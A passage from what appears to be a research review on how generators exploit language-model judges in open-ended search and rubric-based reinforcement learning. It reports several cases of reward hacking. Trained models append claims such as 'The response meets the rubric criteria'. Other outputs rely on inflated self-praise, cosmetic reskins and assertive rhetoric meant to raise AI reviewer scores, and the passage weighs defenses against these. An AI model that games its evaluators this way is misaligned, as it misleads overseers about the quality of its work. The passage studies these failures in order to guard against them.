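The failure is plainest in an earlier version of the project, described in a blog post also called *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*. The researchers evolved reviews of the action film *Die Hard* and measured each review's quality by how similar its embedding was to that of the phrase "Movie review for the film 'Die Hard'". After 500 iterations, the highest-scoring review in one of the cells for positive reviews read, in full, "This is review for the movie Die Hard." It contains no opinion of the film, but it closely matches the reference phrase.

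This embedding judge measured only similarity and had no instruction to assess the writing. The later paper tested whether a language model answering a question would do better. Both kinds of judge guided searches for opinion pieces about eating vegetables and plant-based foods. Half of the searches started with hand-written examples, called seeds, and half with texts the generator had written without seeds. At each step, the program either replaced all the examples in the prompt or changed only one. With the embedding judge, the top texts again drifted toward the wording of the query. The table gives the average human rating of five texts from each search.

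| Search | Embedding judge | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| No seeds, all examples replaced | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Seeds, all examples replaced | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| No seeds, one example changed | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Seeds, one example changed | 2.3 | 3.7 |

People preferred the language-model judge's results in all four comparisons, so replacing a formula with a model's judgment did help here, as the argument for OMNI predicts. It helped least in the first comparison, where the preference was only slight. That search used no seeds and replaced every example, so its population could move furthest from ordinary writing.

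For opinions and stories combined, removing the seeds from the standard version of QDAIF lowered the human quality-diversity score from 0.772 to 0.383 and the average quality rating from 3.90 to 2.23. But the judge's total score did not clearly differ with and without seeds. Bradley and colleagues take this as a possible sign that the search exploited the judge. They suggest that without seeds, the search can drift toward unusual texts that the judge overrates.

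The gap between the judge's ratings and people's is hard to dismiss, but it has two possible causes. The search may have made the texts worse as it raised their scores. Or the texts generated without examples may have been poor from the start and the judge may have always overrated them, which would be bias rather than exploitation. Human ratings of texts from the first hundred iterations would show which is right, but the study has none. The effect also depends on how the search varies its texts. When the program changed one example at a time, the human score was 0.540 without seeds and 0.763 with them, though the table shows that the unseeded search did better on opinion pieces alone.

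### A useful filter and a poor ranking

The evidence from QDAIF can be read as showing that the judge guided the search well enough. Its scores followed human ratings over most of the scale, it placed texts about as reliably as a person, and people liked QDAIF's texts more than those from random search. A less favorable reading is that agreement over most of the scale matters little, because the search spends its later rounds comparing texts at the very top.

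The two readings are compatible, because a judge can be good at rejecting bad texts and poor at ranking good ones. Bradley and colleagues report that people generally gave high ratings to texts the judge scored at 0.8, and they used that score as a pass mark in some of their comparison methods. Those methods scored lower than QDAIF, but only according to the judge whose reliability is in doubt. Having people rate texts from a search that treats all scores above 0.8 as equal would directly test whether gains beyond that point are worth anything.

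These results come from small samples and models that are several generations old. In the later poetry search, GPT-4's ratings of the same poem varied by at most one point between calls, but the human study covered only opinions and stories.

### Newer searches rarely ask people

Three searches published in 2026 evolved research ideas, story premises and images. Each provides part of a comparison between the model judge and people over time, but people did not rate outputs from successive rounds in any of them.

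*EvoGens* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) evolved ideas for research on language technology over three rounds. GPT-4o-mini wrote the ideas, and GPT-5-mini scored them on six qualities, with the most weight on innovativeness. In each round, the program grouped similar ideas and kept the top scorer from each group. The researchers measured novelty separately, as the share of ideas whose embeddings were far from those of the system's starting papers. That share was 0.42 after the first round, 0.38 after the second and 0.40 after the third. Diversity, the share of ideas without a near-duplicate in the set, rose from 0.35 to 0.55.

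Two more rounds of selection for innovativeness therefore did not increase measured novelty. Most of that novelty seems to have come from the instructions for rewriting ideas. The program had the generator search for close literature when revising a high-scoring idea and for remote literature when revising a low-scoring one. When all ideas got the same instruction, novelty dropped from 0.40 to 0.06. The results do not show whether the judge was exploited, because Li and colleagues do not report its average score by round and did not have people rate the ideas. Distance from earlier papers is also a weak measure of true novelty, since a nonsensical idea can be just as distant.

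*StorySpark* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds a story premise in five steps, from the background to the final twist. At each step, it evolves alternatives using a judge's scores for fascination, completeness and originality. The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, served as generator and judge. Four people then rated 20 premises from each of four sources: the system itself; MoPS, which assembles premises from a fixed stock of parts without evolving them; WritingPrompts, a set of titles from a Reddit forum; and Storium, a platform for collaborative storytelling.

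| Source of premises | Fascination: judge, 0–100 | Fascination: people, 1–5 | Originality: judge, 0–100 | Originality: people, 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StorySpark | 87.8 | 2.70 | 83.4 | 3.12 |
| MoPS | 87.1 | 2.90 | 77.8 | 2.66 |
| WritingPrompts | 82.3 | 2.81 | 56.4 | 2.29 |
| Storium | 79.8 | 2.15 | 56.4 | 1.88 |

People confirmed the gain in originality and also put StorySpark first overall, with 3.30 against 3.20 for MoPS. On fascination, the criterion closest to interestingness, the judge ranked StorySpark first and people ranked it third. The top three differed little and had only 20 premises each, so the safest conclusion is that people saw no gain in fascination. The judge's average fascination score was also only 0.7 points higher for StorySpark than for MoPS. A search cannot improve a quality much when the judge gives nearly every candidate the same score for it.

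Yang and colleagues also had GPT-5.2, which took no part in the search, rate the premises again. Its ratings also put StorySpark first overall, with almost the same lead over the strongest alternative as in the ratings from the search's own judge, and an even larger lead in originality. The originality gain is therefore unlikely to be specific to one model. But the human raters rated only finished premises, so nobody knows whether fascination rose, fell or stayed level during the search.

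The Picbreeder replication, *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, comes closest to repeating the fooling images with current models. The same vision-language models bred the images and rated the archive from 1 to 5. To vary the choices, the researchers gave the models up to 1,000 personalities. With ten personalities, one agent looking for "the dry red color of terracotta clay" produced many nearly identical red swatches. With many more personalities, 10% to 20% of the archive consisted of dense, mostly gray patterns that people could not interpret and that were almost absent in the other settings. The researchers compare these patterns to adversarial attacks and suggest that a single pattern might satisfy several personalities at once.

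By one measure, these archives were the most diverse. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a caption for every image, and a program measured how much the captions varied. The archive made with 1,000 personalities scored 0.734, against 0.730 for the archive made by people. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also selected the images, so the measure may share the selector's weakness. If the model describes noise as many different things, noise will score as diverse. The researchers propose captioning the same image several times to see whether the descriptions agree. They compared the archives using such measures and their own inspection, and leave ratings by independent viewers to future work.

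## Outputs that describe themselves as better than they are

A generator can praise its own output within the text it writes. It can open a story by promising an unforgettable twist, or describe a research proposal as the first of its kind. A judge may treat such a claim as evidence that the twist or the new idea exists. The generator can add the claim in one sentence, even when it can't produce the twist or the idea. A search that selects for the judge's score will therefore tend to keep these claims whether or not they are true, which leads to outputs with inflated self-descriptions.

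The clearest measurements come from reinforcement learning on science questions rather than from open-ended search. The judge scores each answer against a rubric, and the reward is the fraction of available points the answer earns. For a question about how the pH of water depends on temperature, one rubric gives 10 points for stating that the pH of pure water is not always 7, 9 for mentioning that water absorbs heat when it splits into ions, and 4 for noting that a pH value should come with a temperature.

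Suppose these were the only criteria. An answer that explains the first two points and omits the third earns 19 of 23 points, or 0.83. An answer that only claims to fully explain all three deserves 0, but earns 1 if the judge believes it. The claim can outscore a real explanation because it covers every criterion at once, while a real explanation may contain gaps and mistakes.

### A derivation in name only

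Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, compared two ways of preparing a small model for reinforcement learning on a rubric score. In both, a larger teacher model saw the rubric and the student did not. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the student learned to reproduce complete answers written by the teacher. In on-policy distillation (OPD), the student wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the next word at each point. Both students were then trained by reinforcement learning, with Qwen3-32B as the judge, returning only true or false for each criterion.

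After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the researchers used a program to search the students' answers for mentions of the rubric and for phrases describing an answer's own correctness, structure or length. It flagged 75.2% of the SFT student's answers and 1.7% of the OPD student's. The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers and told it not to give credit for bare claims. The SFT student's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the OPD student's fell from 0.894 to 0.889.

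One physics question asked for a Boltzmann distribution (the probability of each arrangement of particles at a given temperature) when the particles must stay a minimum distance apart. The SFT student's answer described itself as presenting the counting argument, then the partition function (the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one), and then the distribution. It also included the sentence "The answer is at least 7000 words long" and ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it 1.000. The claim about length was almost certainly false, because the judge's default limit on total input was 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 7,000 English words usually take more than that.

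The OPD student gave the partition function as Z = Σ e^(−βE), where E is the energy of an arrangement and β depends on the temperature. It restricted the sum to arrangements with the required spacing and gave the probability of each one as e^(−βE)/Z. The judge gave this answer 0.648.

Because the answers without flagged phrases kept their old scores, the flagged ones must have lost 0.57 on average. The claims also weakened the training signal. The algorithm learns by comparing eight answers to the same question, and for 41.2% of the questions the judge gave all eight full marks. The rubric score for those groups could not train the SFT student to favor answers with a derivation over answers without one.

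The OPD student's small drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 1.7% of its answers were regraded. Its average could hardly have fallen by more than 0.017, whatever the quality of the rest. In a broader check, GPT-4o-mini graded every answer to a separate set of science questions, using a prompt that warned against such shortcuts. For students with 7 billion parameters, OPD followed by reinforcement learning still scored higher, but only slightly (0.829 to 0.815). The two gaps are not directly comparable because the judge and the questions were different, but 0.404 still describes only one point in one training run and is not a general estimate of how good SFT-trained models are.

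### Where the habit comes from

Wang and colleagues suggest that the SFT student picked up the habit before reinforcement learning began. The teacher's prompt for written answers told it to maximize the rubric score without mentioning the rubric or the scoring. The teacher's answers may have contained assurances of completeness alongside real content. A weaker student could copy the assurances more easily than the content, and reinforcement learning would then make them more frequent because the judge rewarded them.

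In another run, the researchers dropped the instruction to maximize the score and asked the teacher only for a complete answer. The SFT student still exploited the judge, but now by writing instructions for an answer. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and to discuss performance, but did neither itself. The judge gave this answer 30 points out of 30. By step 896, a rule that looked for lists of such instructions flagged 42.6% of the answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

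A model may learn this habit without a teacher's example. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a 7-billion-parameter model, using several judges in separate runs. They tested the results on 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as word limits. Before training, 10 answers ended with a summary or self-assessment, and one explicitly claimed to comply with the instructions. After training against a judge called Rubric-ARM, the counts were 133 and 56. With a similar judge, Rubric-RM, they were 17 and 1. A rare habit can therefore spread if the judge rewards it, and some judges reward it much more than others.

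Although the model claimed compliance, the share of its answers that followed every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4% under a strict check. Under a looser check, which also accepts an answer if it passes without its first line, last line or formatting marks, the share rose slightly from 74.5% to 75.4%. Much of the drop under the strict check may therefore have come from text that the model added around its answers, perhaps including the claims of compliance. For example, an answer that must end with a set phrase fails if the model adds a sentence about its compliance after that phrase. The model's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which another language model compares answers, rose from 52.9 to 62.0, but most of that gain disappeared after a correction for style.

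### Claims made through vocabulary

An output can also suggest merit without stating it. The boilerplate opening in Wahi's contract-review system, described above, more than tripled the pass rate for reasoning. It didn't call the reasoning good, but it supplied the words that good reasoning about contracts usually contains.

The scoring system made this possible. For each clause, it checked whether the agent had classified the clause correctly, picked out the offending words, and given written reasons that matched a human reviewer's. The first two checks were simple comparisons with the reviewer's decision and highlighted text, but a language model judged the third. In one case, the agent and the reviewer both rejected a clause that set a revenue target. The agent objected that the contractor did not control the result, while the reviewer said the clause belonged in another type of contract.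 The judge failed the agent because a standard phrase was missing.

A judge that fails sound reasons because they lack a phrase will probably pass weak reasons that include it. Some of the increase may therefore come from sound explanations that the judge would previously have failed. Either way, the agent was no better at finding defects, which the researchers could see because they measured precision separately. A search for interesting stories or ideas often has no such second measure.

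### From answers to interestingness

Judges of interestingness often read the generator's own account of a candidate. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) searches for revealing tests of language models using the "interestingly new" check described above, so its judge reads the generator's text for each new group of tasks. If the text presents routine arithmetic as a test of creative reasoning, the judge has to notice the error from the tasks themselves.

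The claim that such searches will select for self-praise, as the SFT student's training did, is inferred rather than measured. In the rubric experiments, the judge had to decide whether an answer contained something, which it could check directly. Interestingness is vaguer, so a judge could rely more on what the candidate claims. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly examined how presentation affects model judges' assessments of novelty.

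Language-model judges are already generous, which is one reason to expect that self-praise will sway them. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), language models were given research ideas with related work and rated the ideas' novelty from 1 to 5. They mostly gave ratings of 3 or 4, and consistently looked for some aspect of novelty even where there was none. A proposal that claims to be novel in a particular way supplies such an aspect.

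Kousha and Thelwall (2026) report similar evidence in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, a study of ChatGPT's scores for 99,245 articles that British universities had submitted to a national assessment. ChatGPT saw only titles and abstracts. In health and life sciences, abstracts with phrases such as "a novel approach" scored 0.116 points higher for originality on a four-point scale, but only 0.023 higher for significance and 0.002 higher for rigor. The phrases may have raised the originality scores, but researchers with original work also have more reason to use them, so the correlation does not show that the scores were wrong.

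*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how the way a paper presents its novelty affects its scores. Two language models rewrote 120 machine-learning papers to present their novelty more assertively or more cautiously, under instructions to preserve the methods and findings. Across five model reviewers, the assertive versions gained an average of 0.19 points on a ten-point scale, and the cautious versions lost 0.35. The effects differed between reviewers, sometimes even in direction. If interestingness judges behave similarly, a search that relies on them may penalize cautiously worded proposals more than it rewards assertive ones.

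In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a method closer to an actual search. Their program wrote four new versions of a paper's abstract, had a model review the paper several times with each version, and kept the version with the highest average rating if it beat the current one. It repeated this for five rounds and left the rest of the paper unchanged. Exaggerating the paper's contributions raised ratings, but writing a new abstract from a faithful summary raised them more. Selecting for a judge's score can therefore work without false claims. Ratings for soundness and contribution rose more than those for presentation, although the papers' experiments hadn't changed.

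The abstract made up only about 3.5% of each conference paper. When the researchers tried fresh abstracts on journal articles about twice as long, the attack was generally weaker, possibly because the reviewers had more text to weigh besides the abstract. The effect could be larger in open-ended searches, where a candidate is often a paragraph long and its self-description may be most of what the judge reads. However, these judges usually compare a candidate with its neighbors in the archive. Once every archived idea is described as the first of its kind, that description no longer distinguishes a new idea, though an idea without it may be at a disadvantage.

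### Asking the judge for quotations

One defense is to tell the judge to ignore bare claims and to quote the content that earns each point. *OPD Before RL* used this approach for regrading. Across 4,096 answers from the SFT student, 3,082 of them flagged, the average score fell from 0.830 to 0.422 when the judge regraded with the new prompt. A further check removed credit where a quotation was missing, was only a heading, or asked for an answer without giving one. This lowered the average only to 0.404, so about 96% of the drop came from the judge's second reading. The new prompt both warned against bare claims and demanded quotations, so the experiment does not show which mattered more.

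The version for GPT-4o-mini was stricter. It numbered the lines of each answer, and a script confirmed that every quotation matched the cited line exactly. The judge could skip the quotation when the evidence was a property of the whole response. That exception is hard to avoid because no single line shows that an essay is well organized. But it also allows claims about overall quality without a quotation to support them.

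An exact match proves only that the answer contains the quoted sentence, so an invented formula passes as easily as a correct one. The researchers also applied the new prompt only after training, to answers developed under a more lenient judge, rather than using it as the reward. A generator trained against the stricter judge might learn to write easily quoted sentences that look like evidence.

Instructions to be skeptical can also make a judge harsher without making it more discerning. Li, Wang and colleagues repeated their test with a prompt that demanded concrete evidence for high ratings and told reviewers not to reward presentation. Ratings fell by 1.36 points on average, but the average gap between assertive and cautious versions rose from 0.47 to 0.61, and the researchers found no consistent change in sensitivity. A similar instruction probably worked so well on the science answers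 because their content was missing, which a careful reader can see. The two versions of each paper contained the same findings and differed only in confidence.

A quotation can show what an idea contains, but not that the idea is new. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for model reviewers, checks their statements about novelty against earlier literature. It counts a statement that a paper is new as supported whenever the search finds no close match, but requires a specific earlier paper to support a statement that it is not new. One reviewing system called contributions novel in 83% of its statements, compared with 62% for human reviewers. It also scored highest for supporting its statements with literature. A judge can therefore do well on a check of its evidence while agreeing too readily with authors' claims of novelty.

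Other defenses keep an output's claims about itself from affecting the verdict. Liu and Wang's judge runs a small program to check anything that can be counted. In one test, an answer needed at least 15 occurrences of the letter p. Rubric-ARM, which only reads the answers, repeatedly preferred one with 13 to one with 16, while the judge with the program chose correctly all six times. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a verifier solves a math problem itself before comparing its result with the candidate's. Training against an ordinary judge raised the share of answers it passed from about 65% to between 81% and 86% in three of five runs, while the share of correct answers stayed near 24%. With the independent verifier, the number of answers passed stayed within one of the number actually correct, although accuracy did not clearly improve.

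A judge cannot check interestingness by counting letters or by working out the correct answer in advance. The nearest equivalent is to remove the generator's description and show the judge only what the candidate does, such as a recording of an agent attempting a new task, next to recordings of similar tasks from the archive. This suits games, programs and robot tasks. It is much harder for research ideas, because until someone runs the experiment, the proposal's description of the idea is most of the evidence.

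## Surface changes that the judge rates as new

A generator can also earn a high novelty rating through cosmetic variation, which changes an output's wording, theme or appearance but not what it does. This doesn't require the false claims described above, since an accurate description can still use unfamiliar words. One reskinned game does little harm, but if the judge rates each reskin as a discovery, the archive can fill with copies that are counted as new.

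### Telling a new look from a new idea

A useful test is to ask what would differ for someone who used the output, which is easiest to do with games. *CreativeGame* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates small browser games. The paper separates a game's core from its presentation, and changes outside the core are cosmetic. The core covers the players, the possible states and actions, the rules that lead from one state to the next, and what players can observe. It also covers feedback, resources, outcomes, players' preferences among those outcomes, and the challenge.

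Turning the bird in *Flappy Bird* into a submarine changes only the pictures. If murky water also hides the next gate until the last second, players see less and have to play differently, so the core of the game has changed too.

Renaming an algorithm does not change what it computes. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) examined a model-written proposal for measuring how uncertain a language model is about its answers. The proposal used a "resonance graph" where an earlier paper had used a weighted adjacency matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected. The rest of the method also matched the earlier paper part by part, and that paper's authors confirmed the overlap. But a change can be a real discovery even when the results are identical, as with a program that sorts a list in a tenth of the time.

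Two hypotheses are the same if the same observations would count against both. "Poor sleep weakens memory" and "insufficient nightly rest impairs recall" make nearly the same prediction. Replacing "poor sleep" with "late bedtimes" is a smaller edit, but it produces a new prediction about people who go to bed late and still sleep for eight hours.

The hardest case is an old method applied to a new field. Suppose a proposal uses a method for tracing the ancestry of DNA sequences to work out which medieval manuscripts were copied from which. Showing that the method can trace scribes' errors from copy to copy would be a discovery, even though the method is old. But a generator could propose the same method for a hundred other fields by changing one noun, and often only a trial can show which of these transfers work. Until then, a judge can check whether the proposal gives a specific reason to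 expect the method to fit, such as that scribes reproduce earlier scribes' mistakes.

Whether an output counts as new also depends on what it is compared with. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses Margaret Boden's distinction between ideas new to their creator and ideas new to history. Comparing a candidate with the archive can show only that it is new to the search. A rediscovered algorithm isn't new to the field, though it may still be a useful parent for later candidates.

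### How a repeat gets past the judge

The judge usually compares a candidate with only a few archived neighbors, so the candidate can differ from all of them and still repeat something else in the archive. Programs often find these neighbors by embedding, and *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026), a paper on judging research ideas, describes embedding methods as largely limited to surface similarity. A renamed copy's embedding may therefore be far from the original's, so the judge never compares the two.

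A small comparison set can also make a judge miss repetition it would otherwise have recognized. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, GPT-5.4 assessed a model-written proposal for learning representations of taste and smell from images, text, sound and molecular structure. Without related papers, it rejected the idea as a broad combination of known components. Given five abstracts, it accepted the idea as novel, noting that none covered the whole proposal. GPT-5.4 had been prompted to assess novelty relative to the papers supplied, much as an archive-based judge compares a candidate with its neighbors. In another case, the judge made the opposite error when it matched each part of an idea to a different paper and dismissed a combination that human reviewers had praised as new.

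The judge may also lack information about the earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 model-written research documents, rather than to rate their novelty. The experts found copied or heavily borrowed methods in 12 of them (24%), and the source papers' authors confirmed the overlap. The closest copies had passed an automated check in which a model searched the literature and compared the results. A model had also picked most of the proposals through a tournament, but the study did not examine the rejected proposals, so it doesn't show whether selection favored copies.

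Gupta and Pruthi then had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers. When given the source paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each recognized about 89% of the copies. When they had to search for the source, Claude recognized 51% and GPT-4o 69%. From memory alone, Claude recognized 1% and GPT-4o 33%, probably because GPT-4o had written the copies. Two other tools, the academic search system OpenScholar and the plagiarism checker Turnitin, caught none of the 36 copies they received. All the test proposals were copies, so these figures don't show how often a detector would wrongly flag original work as copied.

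The main difficulty with disguised copies, then, is finding the source. Better search helps less when an idea combines many common parts, because no single paper contains it. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with unlimited web searches, cost ten times as much as Claude Opus 4.6 with the standard retrieval of five abstracts and still scored 11 points lower. *AgentRxiv* (2025), which describes a system for automated research, illustrates that work can pass a plagiarism check without being very new. Three plagiarism detectors found nothing in the abstracts of the system's best papers, but the researchers read the work themselves and found that some of the better discoveries were mainly small changes to existing algorithms.

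A judge can rate novelty more accurately when it sees all the earlier attempts. Bhushan and colleagues studied agents in machine-learning competitions and had three people rate how much each of 300 attempts differed from earlier ones in the same run, from 0 (routine, such as adjusting a learning rate) to 4 (transformational). GPT-5 received the plan and code for the current attempt and all earlier ones. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.73, compared with 0.64 for the embedding distance to the nearest earlier attempt. Removing parts of the judge's prompt lowered the correlation only to between 0.68 and 0.71, so this judge was not especially sensitive to its instructions.

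Each run had at most ten attempts, which fit in one prompt. To compare attempts with as many as 3,747 human solutions, the researchers again had to use embeddings to choose a handful of neighbors. They first had a model summarize all the code in the same way, so that differences in coding style would matter less. They also suggest using the ratings as a novelty bonus for future agents. The correlation of 0.73 may not hold in that use, because it comes from attempts that no search had selected for the judge's approval.

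### Why cheap differences win

Even with an accurate judge, a generator can get more games accepted by copying than by inventing. Suppose that one in 50 attempts at a new game rule works, and that the judge accepts 90% of those that do. If failed attempts are never accepted, a hundred attempts yield 1.8 acceptances on average. If the judge also rejects 90% of reskins, which are existing games with only surface changes, a hundred reskins yield ten acceptances, more than five times as many. A generator trained on these rewards will learn to reskin. Even without training, the archive will fill with reskins, and later games will be generated from them.

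The OMNI researchers warned that formulas rewarding diversity could produce such superficially different solutions, and later training experiments have produced them. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model trained on school math problems with one reward for a correct final answer and another for responses that differed from one another. The model learned to answer correctly and then add random text. The researchers tried to stop this by multiplying the diversity reward by the similarity between the response and the question, but the model then added text superficially related to the question. The padding did not occur when a reward model scored the whole response instead of only the final answer.

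*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) notes that being different is much easier than being correct on hard problems, which makes surface changes attractive. Its method caps the diversity reward and gives it only to correct solutions. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) similarly rewards diversity only when a response meets a quality threshold. Such conditions stop a generator from earning rewards with junk, but a reskin of a good game can still pass them because the game underneath is good.

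Ignoring the task is another easy way to be different, and it would be the best strategy for a generator rewarded only for its novelty score. In Bhushan and colleagues' comparison with human solutions, GPT-5's attempts averaged 1.42 for novelty on a scale from 0 to 4, while solutions written for an unrelated competition averaged 2.39. The researchers used the unrelated solutions as a ceiling, to show that the agents' novelty was not simply irrelevance.

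### When the wording changes and the idea does not

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* tested whether an idea's format affects its rating. A model rewrote each abstract as a short plan with two fields, purpose and mechanism, and six judges again chose the more novel idea in each pair. In pairs with one human idea and one model idea, accuracy fell by 11.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.6. It changed by less than three points for the three GPT judges. But when judging one idea at a time, GPT-5.2 lost 6.3 points and GPT-5.4 lost 8.2.

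These losses don't directly measure exploitation. Sonnet's ties, which counted as failures, rose from 35% to 48% of pairs. The rewriting instructions also excluded specific numbers, so some ideas may have lost useful detail. Both ideas in a pair had the same format, whereas a generator would look for a format that favors its own idea. The experiment doesn't show how large that advantage could be.

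The wording of the judge's question mattered more. Removing the statement that reviewers had found exactly one of the two ideas novel changed 55.8% of GPT-5.4's verdicts on the pairs with model-written ideas. A generator normally can't edit that question, but designers can use it to discourage cosmetic variation. The standard prompt warned judges not to reward haphazard combinations of known methods. Without this and two related warnings, all six judges did worse on pairs that included a model-written idea, by 5 to 13 points when ties counted as half right. Most judges' scores changed little on pairs of human ideas.

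Asking the judge a more specific question can also help. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), judges rated model-written research questions as highly novel and preferred them to questions drawn from real papers. Experts preferred the questions from the papers, which they found broader and less obvious. When asked instead to rate how narrowly each question stuck to its source, the judges gave ratings that aligned strongly with the experts' views on obviousness.

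The most direct test of wording is in *GENIE* (2026), which measures a story's novelty by comparing what happens in it with what happens in other stories written from the same prompt. A model writes questions about the prompt and assigns each to one of six features: characters, perspective, plot, setting, social atmosphere or style. Another model answers the questions for every story and rates how similar the answers are. A story's novelty on a feature is the average of 1 − similarity over that feature's questions and all the comparison stories. Paraphrasing a story should leave the answers, and so the score, almost unchanged.

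To check this, the researchers took 100 model-written stories and made three paraphrases of each, plus versions that each changed a single feature. They scored all the versions with GENIE and five existing measures. The table gives the average change in score divided by the standard deviation of the changes, so a larger number means a more consistent change.

| Measure | New plot | New setting | Paraphrase |
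|---|---|---|---|
| GENIE | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Embedding distance | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Compression ratio, a measure of repeated wording | 0.01 | 1.08 | 1.25 |
| Creativity Index, based on overlapping phrases | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.29 |
| NoveltyBench, a model that groups similar answers | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| LitBench, a model trained on story preferences | −0.33 | −0.48 | −0.94 |

All five existing measures responded more consistently to a paraphrase than to a new plot. Embedding distance changed by only about 0.01 on average in both cases, and the researchers count it as robust to paraphrase. Even so, a search that rewards embedding distance would gain about as much from rewording a story as from changing its plot.

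LitBench is the closest of these to a judge of interestingness, and it rated the paraphrases lower than the originals. Rewording therefore doesn't automatically raise such a model's score. But the experiment used ordinary paraphrases and did not search for high-scoring ones, so a search could still find the few that do raise it.

*GENIE* counts setting as content, so it would also reward moving the same plot to a lunar colony. That is reasonable for fiction, where setting can be much of the substance, but in a game the change may be only a reskin. Because *GENIE* reports the features separately, designers can at least see when only the setting has changed.

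### A reward for new rules

Ma and colleagues tried to design a reward that distinguishes a game's core from its presentation. They considered a model's creativity rating too weak a guide because GPT-class models tend to give 7 out of 10 regardless of the game. They also worried that optimizing the rating would produce games that "sound creative" without playing differently.

Their system plans each game in terms of mechanics, which are rules that change what players can do, how the game responds, or what players know, earn or aim for. Ideally, the difference between a game G and its new version G′ is the set of core mechanics that appear in only one of them. If that set is empty, the change is cosmetic. In practice, the system approximates this with the following reward:

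Reward = 0.20M + 0.25S + 0.20N + 0.15C + 0.10R − 0.15K − 0.10L

- M measures how fully the game implements the planned mechanics.
- S measures structural change, based on the mechanics added, modified and removed.
- N measures novelty relative to an archive of 774 mechanics.
- C is a model's creativity rating out of 10, minus 3 and divided by 7, with the result kept between 0 and 1.
- R is the score from a test of whether the code runs.
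- K is a penalty for changes that are only cosmetic.
- L is a penalty for missing essentials, such as input handling.

The system halves the reward if the game fails the runtime test and cuts it to a quarter if a separate playability score is below 0.6.

The example below compares a reskin with a game that has new rules, using invented inputs. Both run without errors, and the model rates the reskin as more creative. The middle column shows the same reskin if the system mistakes its renamed rules for new ones.

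| Term | Reskin, recognized | Reskin, mistaken for new rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, planned mechanics | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| S, structural change | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| N, novelty of mechanics | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C, creativity rating | 0.86 (9 out of 10) | 0.86 (9 out of 10) | 0.57 (7 out of 10) |
| R, runtime score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| K, cosmetic penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| L, missing essentials | 0 | 0 | 0 |
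| **Reward** | **0.08** | **0.68** | **0.64** |

When the system recognizes the reskin, the reskin earns 0.129 for creativity and 0.10 for running, then loses 0.15 for being cosmetic. The penalty equals the most that the creativity rating can add, so even the highest rating would only cancel it. If the plan had been to keep all the old rules, M could be 1, but the reward would still be 0.28. The game with new rules would earn 0.30 even if it failed its runtime test with a score of 0.6, provided it passed the playability check.

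The result reverses when the system mistakes renamed rules for new ones. The reskin then earns slightly more than the game with real changes, because three terms worth up to 0.65 rely on the list of mechanics. Ma and colleagues describe the main signals as deterministic calculations in Python but don't explain exactly how the system extracts the mechanics from a game. If a language model does part of this work, it can list an old rule under a new name, and the Python calculations will then count that rule as new. The mistake would affect the reward through these three terms as well as through the creativity rating.

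The runtime test has two stages. The first always runs and checks the code, without executing it, for problems such as unbalanced brackets, a game loop that never starts or a missing input listener. Each error lowers the score by 0.20 and each warning by 0.05. The second stage, which is optional, opens the game in a browser, sends some basic inputs and checks that the game draws a picture without reporting errors. If a game fails, a model tries to repair it and the system tests it again.

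Ma and colleagues argue that optimization cannot game this signal because the signal comes from running the code. That applies only when the browser stage runs, since code can contain everything the first stage checks for and still not work. A reskin of a working game will usually pass both stages, so the test protects against broken games but not repeated ones.

The paper's examples include new rules. In a game based on *Plants vs. Zombies*, energy generators at first only blocked friendly shots. Two versions later, they stored the blocked shots and released them as a stronger attack, which gave players a reason to block their own fire. But Ma and colleagues present only four such sequences, and just 9 of the system's 71 lineages contain more than one saved version, so the system has done little optimization against the reward. They did not check the creativity ratings against people's.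 The paper also reports no tests with individual parts of the system removed, so it doesn't show whether the cosmetic penalty or the low weight on creativity made any difference.

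## Persuasive framing and opponents who contest it

A generator can also win a higher rating through persuasive framing, which is rhetoric added around unchanged content, such as a confident tone or a compliment to the reader. Unlike the inflated self-description discussed earlier, persuasive framing adds nothing that a fact-checker could mark false. The claim "No earlier story has used this twist" may be false, whereas "A careful reader will appreciate this twist" is hard to disprove, and deleting it removes no information about the story. A judge that demands evidence can therefore expose a false claim, but this defense doesn't work against compliments because they contain nothing to check.

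### Seven appeals added to wrong answers

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested persuasion on 14 model judges. They took 40 questions from one mathematics benchmark and up to 100 from each of five others, ranging from school arithmetic to college-level statistics. GPT-4o wrote a solution with deliberate errors for each question, and people checked that its reasoning was coherent enough to follow. The judges then scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without one of seven appeals:

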